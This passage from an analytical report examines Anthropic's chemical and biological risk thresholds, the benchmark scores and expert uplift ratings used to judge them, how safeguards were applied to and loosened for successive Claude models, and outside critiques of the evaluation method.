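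The first task also shows that these scores are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's best model in September 2026 did no better on it than Opus 4 had, though few would argue that the two are equally capable. Opus 4's score was the best of five attempts, which may have inflated it, and Anthropic may have changed the scoring since. The VCT has a similar problem. Claude Mythos 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on an updated version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older version. Anthropic considered these differences meaningless. All four scores are more than twice the expert average.

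On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest model, as meeting CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards. It had released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 a year earlier. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, which did about as well as or better than Claude Sonnet 5 but worse than Opus 5. The stronger safeguards reached Anthropic's large models in May 2025, its mid-sized models in September 2025 and its small models by October 2026. A fixed rule applied to steadily improving models would produce this sequence.

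The decision on Haiku 5.5 also makes it less likely that Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 to avoid the cost of screening. Screening adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheap model, so a company deciding on cost would have been most reluctant to protect its smallest one. However, Anthropic may have made its classifiers cheaper to run by 2026.

### The same doubt about novel weapons

Anthropic has shifted its focus to CB-2, its threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to such work. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, it launched Mythos 5 and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards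 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic responded with expanded safeguards that also restrict biology research with both harmful and beneficial uses. In 2025, it took precautions with Opus 4 after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It decided that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were below CB-2 but restricted them anyway, so its safeguards no longer depend directly on whether a model reaches a threshold.

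The expanded safeguards blocked much harmless work. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, by about 85%, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This is the largest known relaxation since Opus 4, but it was meant to reduce false alarms and did not reverse any verdict.

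The evidence on CB-2 comes mainly from human judgments, which often differ. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median rating from biology experts was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5.

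In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This supports the view that models help trained people move into neighbouring fields, but there were only five teams, and none worked without a model.

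MCNAIR pointed out this dependence on human-intensive evaluations in an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic again found that its latest model did not reach CB-2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

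Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a 16-hour exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only in September. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

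Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. "The frog continues to boil," he wrote, using an image Anthropic had used when testing Opus 4 for ASL-4. He also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Reed and colleagues had found that Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 did not specify this either.
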